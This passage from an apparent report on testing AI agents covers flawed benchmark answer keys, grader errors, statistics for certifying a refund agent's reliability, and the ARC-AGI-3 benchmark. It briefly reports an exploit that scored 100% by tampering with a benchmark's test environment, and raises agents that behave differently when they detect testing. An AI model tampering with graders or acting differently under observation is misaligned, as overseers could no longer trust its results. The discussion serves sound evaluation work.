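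The airline half of τ-bench was much worse. Rabanser and colleagues treat 24 of its 50 tasks as faulty, following an audit in *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), and use only the other 26. In one faulty task, the official solution gives a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only if the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wants to do neither. An agent could pass by issuing the certificate against the policy, but failed if it followed the policy.

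Other tasks were ambiguous. A simulated customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when two cards were on file and the grader accepted only one. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such problems limited scores to roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks. After they corrected the answers and clarified the instructions, GPT-5's airline score rose from 45% to 79%.

The errors also affect some reliability metrics more than others. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident, which lowers its calibration score. Princeton's *Benchmark* pages list a best calibration score of 0.74 for the full set of 50 tasks and 0.93 for the cleaned set. Consistency did not improve as dependably, probably because an agent that does the right thing five times is still consistent if it is marked wrong each time.

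Exams written by experts also contain wrong answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. The review covered only text-only questions that needed several steps of reasoning and an exact answer, so the error rate for the whole exam may be different. A model that scored 90% on those 99 questions would have to match some of the wrong answers.

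Easier questions can contain errors too. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) re-examined fifteen older benchmarks that researchers had largely abandoned as saturated. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. In a sample of 300 arithmetic problems from the SVAMP benchmark, they removed 27 bad questions and corrected the answers to three more. The official answer to one problem was two bags of cookies, although the problem itself gave the number as 14.

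On most of the fifteen benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent failures were faults in the questions or answers, so people who had dismissed the last few percent as noise were partly right. The remaining failures were genuine, and some were on very simple questions. In one question, someone stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea because "it got full of ink", and most of the models answered that the pen, rather than the coffee, had filled with ink.

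Those models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes. The method is still good, because a developer can learn something from every failure on a clean test. For instance, Vendrow and colleagues found that when asked for the second of two events, several models gave the first more than 85% of the time. People can predict and work around this kind of failure, as they can with agent A's.

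### Graders that make mistakes

Even with a correct answer key, a grader can misjudge an agent's work. Software benchmarks usually grade a repair by running tests on the repaired program. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which 93 developers examined 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, and flagged 61% of them because their tests might reject a valid repair. The benchmark's makers later selected 500 of the tasks that passed the review, but 26 of these still had tests that accepted wrong repairs.

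Agents can also interfere with a grader. Zhang and colleagues describe a demonstration in which an exploit scored 100% on three well-known benchmarks without solving any tasks. The graders ran their tests in an environment that the agent could modify, and accepted the results without verifying them.

Some work is hard to grade with a fixed program. A database shows how much money the refund agent sent, but not whether the agent told the customer the truth about the refund. Testers increasingly use language models to judge such work, either by reading it or by writing a checking program for each task.

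Zhang and colleagues tested the second approach by comparing model-written graders with official graders that they had first checked themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which the two graders agree and *p*ₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. The correction matters most for good agents. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, a useless grader that passes everything will be right 90% of the time, but its kappa will be 0.

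The graders from Zhang and colleagues' own system reached a kappa of 0.79 on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, but only 0.47 on Terminal-Bench. When the model-written graders returned a wrong verdict, they had usually rejected correct work.

Such rejections have a larger effect when an agent has to succeed every time. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of correct refunds at random, a perfect agent will score about 98% on single attempts but only about 85% on pass^8, which requires success on all eight attempts. The tester may conclude that the agent is inconsistent when the errors are the grader's.

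A model that reads the work directly also relies too heavily on the answer key. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven models written solutions to physics problems and asked them to look for errors. When the researchers replaced the correct answer in the key with a false one that matched a flawed solution, the share of flawed solutions flagged fell by 66 percentage points. When they paired sound solutions with a false answer, flagging rose by 58 points. In most of the newly flagged cases, the model marked an error partway through reasoning that was correct. Using such a model as a second check therefore offers little protection against a wrong answer key.

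Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their safety metrics depend on a model's judgement. They used GPT-4o, which is now old, to find violations and rate their severity. A tester who relies on such a grader should have people re-mark some of the work it passed as well as some it failed. Rechecking only the failures would catch correct work that the grader rejected but miss wrong work that it accepted. For the airline, accepting wrong work is the worse mistake, since a refund to the wrong card would be recorded as a success.

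## How a reliability threshold could be set and tested

When a supplier promises that its refund agent is "99% reliable", the airline needs three more details to turn that figure into a threshold: which requests it covers, what counts as a failure, and how much testing would show that the agent has reached 99%. The airline should settle these before testing begins, because a company that has seen the results can adjust its definitions until the agent passes. Engineers who follow IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems, already write the pass and fail criteria into a plan before validation begins (IEC, 1997).

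### Describing the job and its failures

The airline's written rules already list the agent's inputs and permitted actions. For a test, the airline must also record the exact model, instructions, tools and permissions, because the result will apply only to that combination. It also needs to know the actual mix of customer requests. If a third of them arrive on days when storms ground dozens of flights, a test built from requests made on quiet days would reveal little about how the agent performs on its busiest days.

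*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends listing forbidden actions and excluded uses as well. In both of its worked examples, the description of the exclusions is longer than the claim. The refund agent's exclusions would include bookings made through travel agents and messages in other languages. The test should still contain some of these requests, because customers will send them and the agent should pass them to staff.

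Next, the airline sorts failures by severity and sets a limit for each class. It might choose these:

| Class | Examples | Maximum rate |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | Refunds the wrong card; shows one customer another's booking | 1 in 1,000 |
| Moderate | Refunds the wrong amount; promises cash when only credit is due | 1 in 100 |
| Minor | Passes a simple case to staff | 1 in 20 |

A single limit on all failures would be a mistake, because it would count a refund to the wrong card and a needless referral to staff as equally bad.

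The airline also has to decide how to classify a failure that does no harm. If the agent tries to refund the wrong card and the payment system blocks the refund, the customer loses nothing, but the agent has still made a severe error. The financial-services proposal counts such attempts. In its example of an agent that reviews alerts about possible financial crime, the agent fails if it tries even once to contact a customer.

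### Three ways to choose the maximum rate

One way to choose a limit is to compare the cost of failures with the cost of having people check for them. On this approach, the airline can let the agent work unchecked when

*p* × *d* × *L* < *c*

Here *p* is the failure rate, *d* is the share of failures a checker would catch, *L* is the average loss from a failure, and *c* is the cost of checking one request. The left side is the average amount checking would save per request.

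Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and takes two minutes to check a refund, so each check costs $1. The clerk catches nine mistakes in ten, and each refund to the wrong card loses the airline $300. If *p* is the chance that the agent picks the wrong card, checking pays for itself only if *p* × 0.9 × $300 is more than $1, so the agent must make this mistake more than about once in 270 refunds. If the agent can fail in several ways, the airline adds up *p* × *d* × *L* for all of them, where *d* is the share of mistakes the clerk catches and *L* is the loss from each mistake.

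The airline can apply the same inequality to individual refunds. If the agent picks the wrong card once in 500 refunds, a check that costs $1 is worthwhile only for refunds above about $556. Staff could check only the refunds above that amount.

The answer is only as accurate as the estimate of *L*, and a company may count its own losses but overlook its customers'. Air Canada paid for its chatbot's mistake because a customer, Jake Moffatt, took the airline to a tribunal. If he had given up, the mistake would have cost the airline almost nothing. The method also works badly when a failure could kill someone, because people disagree about what price to put in the formula.

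The airline could instead require the agent to do at least as well as the trained staff who handle refunds now. It would give both the same sample of requests and have graders mark the results without knowing whose they were. The staff's work should come from ordinary days, since people are more careful when they know someone is testing them.

Requiring the agent to match trained people doesn't require anyone to estimate the cost of a mistake. It also avoids a standard so strict that customers are left with a manual process that fails more often than the agent would. But equal failure rates do not always mean equal risk. Different clerks make different mistakes, whereas a fault in one agent can affect every customer with the same kind of booking until somebody notices. Staff may also be bad at the job, in which case matching them doesn't show that the agent is reliable.

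Showing that the agent is about as reliable as staff also takes many requests. Suppose both get 1% of requests wrong, and the airline wants to show with 95% confidence that the agent is no more than half a percentage point worse. To have an 80% chance of succeeding, it would need about 4,900 requests handled by staff and another 4,900 handled by the agent. It would need fewer if both handled the same requests and tended to fail on the same ones.

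The last method derives a fixed target from the number of failures people will tolerate. If the airline handles 10,000 requests a month and decides it can tolerate one refund to the wrong card in that time, the agent's limit is one such error per 10,000 requests.

The three methods can produce very different limits for the same failure. This table uses the figures above and assumes that trained clerks pick the wrong card once in 1,000 refunds. The last column gives the number of independent tests the agent would have to complete without a single such failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it meets the limit.

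| Method | Maximum rate | Wrong-card refunds per 10,000 | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | 1 in 270 | 37 | 808 |
| Parity with staff | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 2,995 |
| Fixed target | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 29,956 |

The airline could reasonably start with the cost calculation and tighten the limit wherever trained staff already do better. This would give a limit of 1 in 1,000 for severe failures. Fixed targets make more sense for harms that money can't put right, which is why engineers use them for aircraft and chemical plants.

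### Fixed targets in aviation and industry

Aircraft certification derives the limit for each type of failure from a target accident rate. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the target is less than one accident caused by system failures in 10 million flight hours. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so dividing the target among them limits each to one occurrence in a billion flight hours.

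The training company Sassofia (2024) reports the same limit for catastrophic failures under CS-25, the European standard for large aeroplanes. Engineers call a failure this rare "extremely improbable". The limit applies to each failure condition separately, so an aircraft with 100 conditions, each just meeting it, could have an accident every 10 million hours on average.

IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that keep other equipment safe, such as an emergency shutdown system in a chemical plant. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which level 4 is the strictest. The table gives IEC's published target range for each level.

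| Level | Probability of failing when needed (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to less than 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to less than 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to less than 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to less than 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to less than 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to less than 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to less than 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to less than 10⁻⁵ |

The 2010 edition has the same ranges, according to Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026). Other accounts sometimes get them wrong. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, say that SIL 4 requires a probability of dangerous failure below 10⁻⁵. In the standard, a low-demand system reaches SIL 4 if the probability is below 10⁻⁴, and 10⁻⁵ is the lowest probability engineers may claim for a single system.

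The choice of column, which depends on how often the system has to act, matters as much as the choice of level. Low demand means the system has to act no more than once a year, and Intertek gives the example of a smoke alarm in a home. A system that fails once in 10,000 demands and faces one demand a year fails about once in 10,000 years. A refund agent with the same failure rate and 10,000 requests a month would fail about once a month.

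The hourly column fits the agent better but is far too strict for refunds. At 10,000 requests a month, the agent handles about 14 an hour, so even SIL 1 would allow it to send only about one refund in 1.4 million to the wrong card, or one every 11 years. The airline can start from a tolerable number of failures, as the engineers do, but it shouldn't use their figures.

The numbers also have a limited scope, because IEC accepts that engineers can predict failure rates only for hardware, which wears out or breaks at random. For systematic failures, such as software errors, the standard relies on judgement and careful design methods. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* defines systematic failures as those that follow from a particular cause and disappear only when someone changes the design, the procedures or something similar.

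Many of an AI agent's failures come from persistent faults rather than wear. An agent that always mishandles shared bookings, for example, will keep doing so until somebody changes the agent. The airline can still measure how often such a fault affects its customers, but that rate will rise if more of them share bookings.

### How many tests are enough

If an agent is right exactly 99% of the time, its chance of getting *n* independent requests right in a row is 0.99 to the power of *n*. For 299 requests, this is just under 5%. So an agent that handles 299 typical requests without a failure is either right more than 99% of the time or has been lucky, since a less reliable agent would do this less than one time in twenty. Statisticians would say the test shows a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence.

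For any maximum failure rate *p*, the number of failure-free tests needed is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm. When *p* is small, 3 divided by *p* is a good approximation. Even one failure raises the number considerably:

| Failures allowed | Tests to show 99% | Tests to show 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | About 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | About 6,290 |

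These tests protect the airline from a bad agent, but they can also reject a good one. Suppose the limit for severe failures is 1 in 1,000 and an agent's true rate is 1 in 10,000. The agent still has a 26% chance of being rejected for failing at least once in 2,995 tests. If the airline runs 4,740 tests and allows one failure, the chance of rejecting this agent drops to about 8%.

The airline has to choose between these plans in advance. If it runs 2,995 tests and continues to 4,740 only when the agent fails once, an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%. Letting a supplier start again after each failed attempt is worse, since an agent with a 5% chance of passing on one attempt has a 14% chance of passing at least once in three.

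One set of 3,000 conversations would be enough to test all three of the airline's failure classes. To pass at 95% confidence, the agent could have no severe failures, at most 20 moderate ones and at most about 130 minor ones. Twenty failures in 3,000 is a rate of 0.67%, which is below the 1% limit because an agent whose true rate is over the limit could have fewer failures in the test by luck.

A program can check the database after each conversation, but a person may need to read what the agent told the customer. Reading 3,000 conversations at two minutes each would take a clerk 100 hours and cost $3,000. An airline that processes 10,000 refunds a month by hand, at ten minutes and $5 each, spends $50,000 a month on them, so it could afford the test.

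### When test cases resemble one another

The calculations above assume that the tests are independent, which they often are not. A tester who needs 3,000 conversations may write ten versions of each of 300 scenarios. If the agent misunderstands the fare rule in a scenario, it will probably get most of the ten versions wrong. The 3,000 results therefore provide much less information than 3,000 independent tests would.

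Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. They divide the number of results by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of related cases in each group and *ρ* (the Greek letter rho) measures how closely the results within a group agree. It is 0 if cases in the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always turn out the same way. With ten versions of each scenario and a *ρ* of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, so the 3,000 conversations are worth about 545 independent ones. If the agent passed them all, the airline could claim a success rate of about 99.45%, but not 99.9%.

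The two agents with 90% scores in the previous section are the extreme cases. Agent A always passes or always fails a given task, so its *ρ* is 1 and repeating a task gives no new information. Agent B's attempts are independent, so its *ρ* is 0 and each repeat gives as much information as an attempt at a new task.

A tester can't work out *ρ* from a test that the agent passed perfectly, because without failures nothing shows whether they come in groups. The tester has to take *ρ* from an earlier test with some failures, or be cautious and count only the 300 scenarios.

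This correction shows that many existing tests reveal little about very reliable agents. Rabanser and colleagues ran 26 airline tasks five times each. An agent that passed all 130 runs would have shown a success rate of at least about 97.7% if the runs were independent, but only 89% if repeating a task added no information. The test was large enough to compare agents that fail often, which was the study's purpose, but too small to certify an agent at 99%.

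Records from live use have the same problem. One driverless-car company seemed to be improving, but when Pan and colleagues accounted for how unevenly its failures occurred, they could no longer distinguish that trend from no change.

### Failures too rare to test for

To show that an agent makes a disastrous mistake less than once in a million requests, the airline would need about three million independent tests without a failure. At 10,000 refund requests a month, that would take 25 years, and the agent would be obsolete long before then. Similarly, to show by flight alone that an aircraft meets the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, an airline would have to fly one aircraft continuously for about 340,000 years.

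More testing would not solve the whole problem, because testers can only include situations they know about. If criminals invent a new way to trick refund agents next year, no sample of last year's requests will contain it.

Aircraft engineers therefore rely on design as well as testing. According to Sassofia, they assume that any single part may fail during a flight, however unlikely that is. They use methods such as backup systems to keep such a failure from causing a disaster. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a safe design usually needs two or more of these methods.

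The refund agent could have a backup too. The airline could program its payment system to reject a refund to any card except the one that paid for the booking. Suppose the agent picks the wrong card no more than once in 1,000 refunds, and the payment system misses no more than one such error in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a wrong refund will get through at most once in a million. The airline could test each part about 3,000 times, instead of testing the whole system three million times. (Strictly, two results at 95% confidence guarantee only about 90% confidence in the combination.)

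The calculation is wrong if both parts can fail for the same reason. For example, if the booking record contains the wrong card number, the agent will use that number and the payment system will approve it. A second AI agent may be an especially poor backup. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates would make the pair look much safer than it is. A simple program that compares two card numbers is a better backup.

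Testers can also look for rare failures through accelerated testing, which Pan and colleagues recommend. Engineers create the conditions most likely to cause failures, which for the refund agent could include corrupted records, failing tools and messages with hidden instructions. This finds faults much faster than random sampling, but the failure rate under these conditions differs from the rate customers will experience. To estimate the rate for customers, the airline would need to know how often these conditions occur in normal use.

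### Monitoring and retesting

A pass shows that the agent met the limits on the test requests. To find out whether it still meets them, the airline has to keep grading some of the agent's real work. It can't rely on complaints, because customers who receive too little money will complain, but those who receive too much may not.

Suppose the airline picks 300 conversations at random each month and investigates when it finds two or more severe failures. If the true rate is still 1 in 1,000, it will have a false alarm in about 4% of months. If the rate has risen to 1 in 100, it has an 80% chance of noticing in the first month. A program that compares card numbers can check every refund, so the airline needs sampling only for failures that a person has to judge.

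The number of wrong refunds depends on the number of requests as well as the failure rate. If a strike doubles the number of refund requests, the airline will make twice as many wrong refunds even though the agent's failure rate hasn't changed. IEC has engineers compare both the failure rate and the number of demands with their predictions, and revise their risk analysis if either is too high.

The standard requires anyone who wants to change the system to analyse the effects first and then return to whichever stage of the process the change affects. Under the financial-services proposal, companies would also list in advance which changes cancel a result, which require a partial retest and which make no difference. A new model would cancel the refund agent's result. A new rule about travel credit might require retesting only requests that involve credit. A new logo on the chat window would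 require no retest. In the proposal's two examples, the result also expires after a month even if nothing changes.

Retesting could become a burden if the supplier updates its model every few weeks. The airline could ask the supplier to keep the old version available until the new one has passed.

### Minimum results and staged supervision

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* is a working draft from September 2026. Its authors include a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks and several people who work with MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks. They wrote it partly because US banking regulators had left AI agents out of their April 2026 guidance on the risks of financial models, so banks had no shared standard for judging agents.

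Under the proposal, a company states how independently an agent works, where it operates, which actions it may take and what controls limit it. Before testing, the company also sets minimum results, called floors. An agent that misses a safety floor gets no profile, however good its average is. There are three levels of evidence: the company's own description of the agent, the company's own tests, and tests by an independent assessor.

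If a company says its staff approve everything its agent does, the proposal would also have assessors check whether staff read what they approve. Assessors would look at how long reviewers take and how often they reject something, and would plant harmless mistakes to see whether reviewers catch them. If reviewers approve actions without reading them, the agent counts as working more independently and has to meet the requirements for that level of independence.

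The proposal only partly defines its floors as measurable thresholds. "No attempted prohibited filing" is clear, since one attempt is a failure, but the proposal does not specify how many runs an agent must complete without one, and lists the number of repeats as a question for research. If an agent makes no such attempt in 10 independent runs, the upper bound on its rate of attempts is about 26% at 95% confidence. With 3,000 such runs, the bound falls to about 0.1%. Another floor requires an agent to recognise requests outside its job at a rate above "the mandatory threshold", for which the proposal gives no figure.

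A company could fill these gaps itself, and a framework meant for 52 kinds of financial work probably shouldn't set one number for all of them. But until someone chooses the numbers, two banks could give their agents the same profile after very different amounts of testing.

Another approach is to loosen supervision as an AI system handles more cases. Suppose a clinic lets an AI system prescribe acne creams from a short list without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

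This plan has several features of a good procedure, including a narrow task, limited actions and supervision that continues after the early stages. But the stages depend on how many patients the AI has treated, which measures experience rather than reliability. The stages would work as a threshold only if a stated number of errors kept the AI from moving to the next one.

The number of patients limits what the reviews could show. If physicians found nothing wrong in the first 100 prescriptions, they could be 95% confident that the AI made mistakes in less than 3% of similar cases. After 500 prescriptions without a mistake, that limit would fall to 0.6%. That may well be good enough for acne creams, where most mistakes are probably mild, but not for a drug that could kill one patient in 200 if the AI chose wrongly. The figures also assume that the physicians notice every error, including any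 that harm a patient weeks later.

### Whether published thresholds invite gaming

A company that has to reach a published number has a reason to do so in the easiest way it can. Rabanser and colleagues, who favour requiring agents to meet minimum standards before they leave a pilot, acknowledge that developers could raise their scores without fixing the causes of failure. They also worry that companies will treat a good score as enough to deploy an agent, when it should be only one of several requirements.

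The refund agent's supplier could game the threshold by training the agent on the test cases, making it pass every difficult request to staff, or arguing that a severe failure was only moderate. The airline can prevent much of this by keeping the cases secret, limiting referrals and having someone independent grade the results. For comparisons between companies, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes that an outside assessor run a hidden set of scenarios that changes regularly. The paper's two lower levels of evidence lack this protection because companies assess themselves.

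The airline should make the threshold public and keep only the test cases secret. If the threshold were secret too, customers and regulators could not tell whether it was reasonable, and the airline could quietly relax it if the agent failed.

Gaming is also less of a problem for a bounded task than for a general benchmark, because the test closely resembles the job. A supplier that trains its agent on thousands of realistic refund requests makes it better at refunds, which is what the airline wants. The danger is that the requests are unrealistic, or that the supplier has already seen the ones in the test.

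A pass mark also gives a supplier whose agent has reached 99% little reason to aim for 99.5%, and secrecy can't fix that. The airline could address this with a contract that makes the supplier pay for each failure in live use.

The hardest case is an agent that can tell when it is being tested and behaves differently. The financial-services proposal lists this among its unsolved problems, and secret test cases would not help if the agent could recognise them. The airline's best protection is its monthly sample of real conversations, chosen after they have ended, because the agent could not know which ones someone would check.

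## The case that narrow evaluation misses generality

A pocket calculator would pass almost any reliability test for arithmetic, yet nobody thinks it is intelligent. Its skill came from the engineers who designed it, and it can't learn to do anything else. People who want AI tests to measure generality point out that an agent could likewise pass the airline's refund test using skill its developers built in, without being able to learn other tasks.

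The best-known version of this argument is in Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which contrasts two early ideas about the aim of AI research. Marvin Minsky wanted machines that could perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy, in a later paraphrase, wanted machines to do tasks they "have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". Chollet thinks researchers have mostly tested for Minsky's goal while hoping to reach McCarthy's.

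### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can give a program skill without making it intelligent. One way is to build in what they already know. If an engineer writes a chatbot as a long list of questions and answers, the engineer has done all the thinking, and the program is no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes out a proof.

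Developers can also increase a program's skill by giving it more data. For example, a program could store millions of positions from a video game, each with a good move, and respond to a new position by finding the most similar stored one and making the same move. With enough positions it could play very well, but it would be useless in any situation unlike the ones it had stored.

Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

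Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in AI systems. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with a mind that could have learned many other things.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A fair comparison has to allow for what each system knew at the start, how much practice it had, how wide a range of tasks it faced, and how much those tasks differed from anything it had seen before. Suppose one agent learns to handle refunds from the written rules and ten examples, while another needs 100,000 past cases. Both then get 99% of requests right. A reliability test would score them equally, but by Chollet's definition the first is more intelligent, provided it didn't start with more relevant knowledge.

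This objection also applies to exams, even when a developer combines many of them. If developers know the tasks in advance, they can prepare a system for each one, so Chollet thinks adding more tasks only measures more skills.

It also limits what the airline's robustness tests can show. Chollet ranks systems by how far they can go beyond what they and their designers have already met. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible position doesn't generalise at all. One that recognises cats in new photographs generalises a little, and a robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would generalise much more. People generalise further still, because they can learn entirely new kinds of task. An agent that copes with typos and reworded refund requests is at the level of the cat recogniser, even if it rarely fails.

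The definition does not require a system to be able to learn everything. Chollet thinks human intelligence is also quite specialised. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. On this view, general intelligence comes in degrees, and testers have to choose the range of tasks they care about.

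*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition of intelligence, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. That seems right. If two physicists can solve the same problems, we don't usually call one less intelligent because she took longer to get her degree.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Chollet designed the original ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, to measure intelligence in this sense. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and uses games instead of puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how the foundation built and scored the games.

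The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Players get no instructions on what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers left out numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions like green for "go", so that players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide.

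The designers also tried to make each game different from the rest. They checked whether one program could solve two games in less than half the combined length of two separate programs, which would probably mean the games were too similar. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 harder ones private, half for testing commercial models and half for a competition.

A system's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes:

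level score = (*h* / *a*)²

Here *a* is the system's number of actions and *h* is the median number among the people who completed the level. Thinking doesn't count as an action. A system that needs 20 actions where people need 10 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. A system can get a little extra credit on a level by using fewer actions than the human median, but its score for a game can't exceed 100%.

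Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. A system that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. One that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%. Someone who cares more about whether a system can finish than about how quickly it learns would rank the second system higher.

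The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered it for inclusion if at least two of them finished every level. The human baseline is therefore based on the people who succeeded, and an average member of the public would score well below 100%.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When the games came out, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the highest of the leading models. The later GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30% by late July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in early September.

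Astra's score depended heavily on its harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

The table also gives newer results. For scores with the standard harness, the source is ARC Prize for GPT-6 Astra and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, for the others. Most of the scores with the adapter are in ARC Prize's *Results*.

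| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which also allows a like-for-like comparison of different companies' models. OpenAI had objected to that harness before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

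OpenAI has the better case if the aim is to compare models with people. A person playing one of these games doesn't forget their train of thought after every move, and the adapter contains nothing specific to the games. The standard harness is still useful for showing which models depend most on keeping their reasoning between moves.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it learned to finish the games. Astra kept notes in a compact shorthand it had made up, recording where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make next. When testers also let it run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze game and then extended the program to handle fights and moving patrols.

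Astra used moves efficiently, but not money. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they completed. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the earlier puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

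ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves, so it also ignores prior knowledge and practice, which Chollet's definition takes into account. Astra had learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People bring years of experience to the games too, so it is hard to say what a fair adjustment would be. Still, a model that beats people on moves hasn't necessarily matched them by Chollet's definition.

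ARC Prize said at the launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that AGI had arrived, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

### Practising for the unfamiliar

A test of novelty stops working if developers can prepare for the kind of novelty it contains. The *ARC-AGI-3* report argues that this happened to the earlier ARC puzzles. A model can generate new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on its successes, millions of times. One piece of evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colours by ARC's code numbers, although the testers' instructions never mentioned ARC or the code.

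The foundation made its private games unlike the public ones to prevent this, but a company could still write thousands of games in the same general style. Well-designed software around a model can also raise its score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that used a freely available model and a single graphics card. The agent tested guesses about each game and saved the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any reusable code in files. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3.

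Frieder concludes that the result came from many choices about design and training rather than from any single component. None of that training used the test games, so the agent learned their rules as it played. But by Chollet's reasoning, its designer deserves some of the credit for how well it learned.

Aguilera Briones raises the broader doubt that ARC's puzzles may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. A result from the 2026 competition supports this. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, while the previous year's winner had scored 24% on the private one. A model that small is very unlikely to have much general intelligence.

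Astra's case is different because it is also good at mathematics, programming and much else. Its ARC-AGI-3 score is best read alongside those results, as evidence that its abilities extend to at least one kind of task whose rules it had to discover.

### Tasks that nobody listed

The case for measuring generality doesn't depend on any particular set of games. Chollet argues that a system that will meet situations its designers didn't foresee needs a test of its ability to adapt, because no list of skills can cover those situations. An airline can list what its refund agent does, but not everything its staff will ask of a general assistant, which might translate a hotel's complaint in the morning and fix conflicts in a crew roster in the afternoon.

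Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, make a similar point with a story about engineers who build robots to play sport. One engineer assumes that handball and badminton are the only sports that matter, and builds a robot that excels at both but fails at polo.

Suppose the airline lists the 50 most common uses of its assistant, which make up 80% of requests, and finds that the assistant handles 99% of those requests correctly. Its success rate across all requests could still be anywhere from 79% to 99%, depending on how it handles the untested 20%. Even for the listed uses, the airline would need almost 15,000 tests without a failure to show a 99% success rate for each one separately with 95% confidence.

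The airline could avoid the list by saving a month of real requests and grading a random sample. This would give a good estimate of the average success rate for that month, but much less information about rare uses. Staff might also ask for different things the next month, especially if they hear that the assistant is good. Grading the sample would be hard too, because a person who can check a translation may not be able to check a crew roster.

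### Jobs that join tasks together

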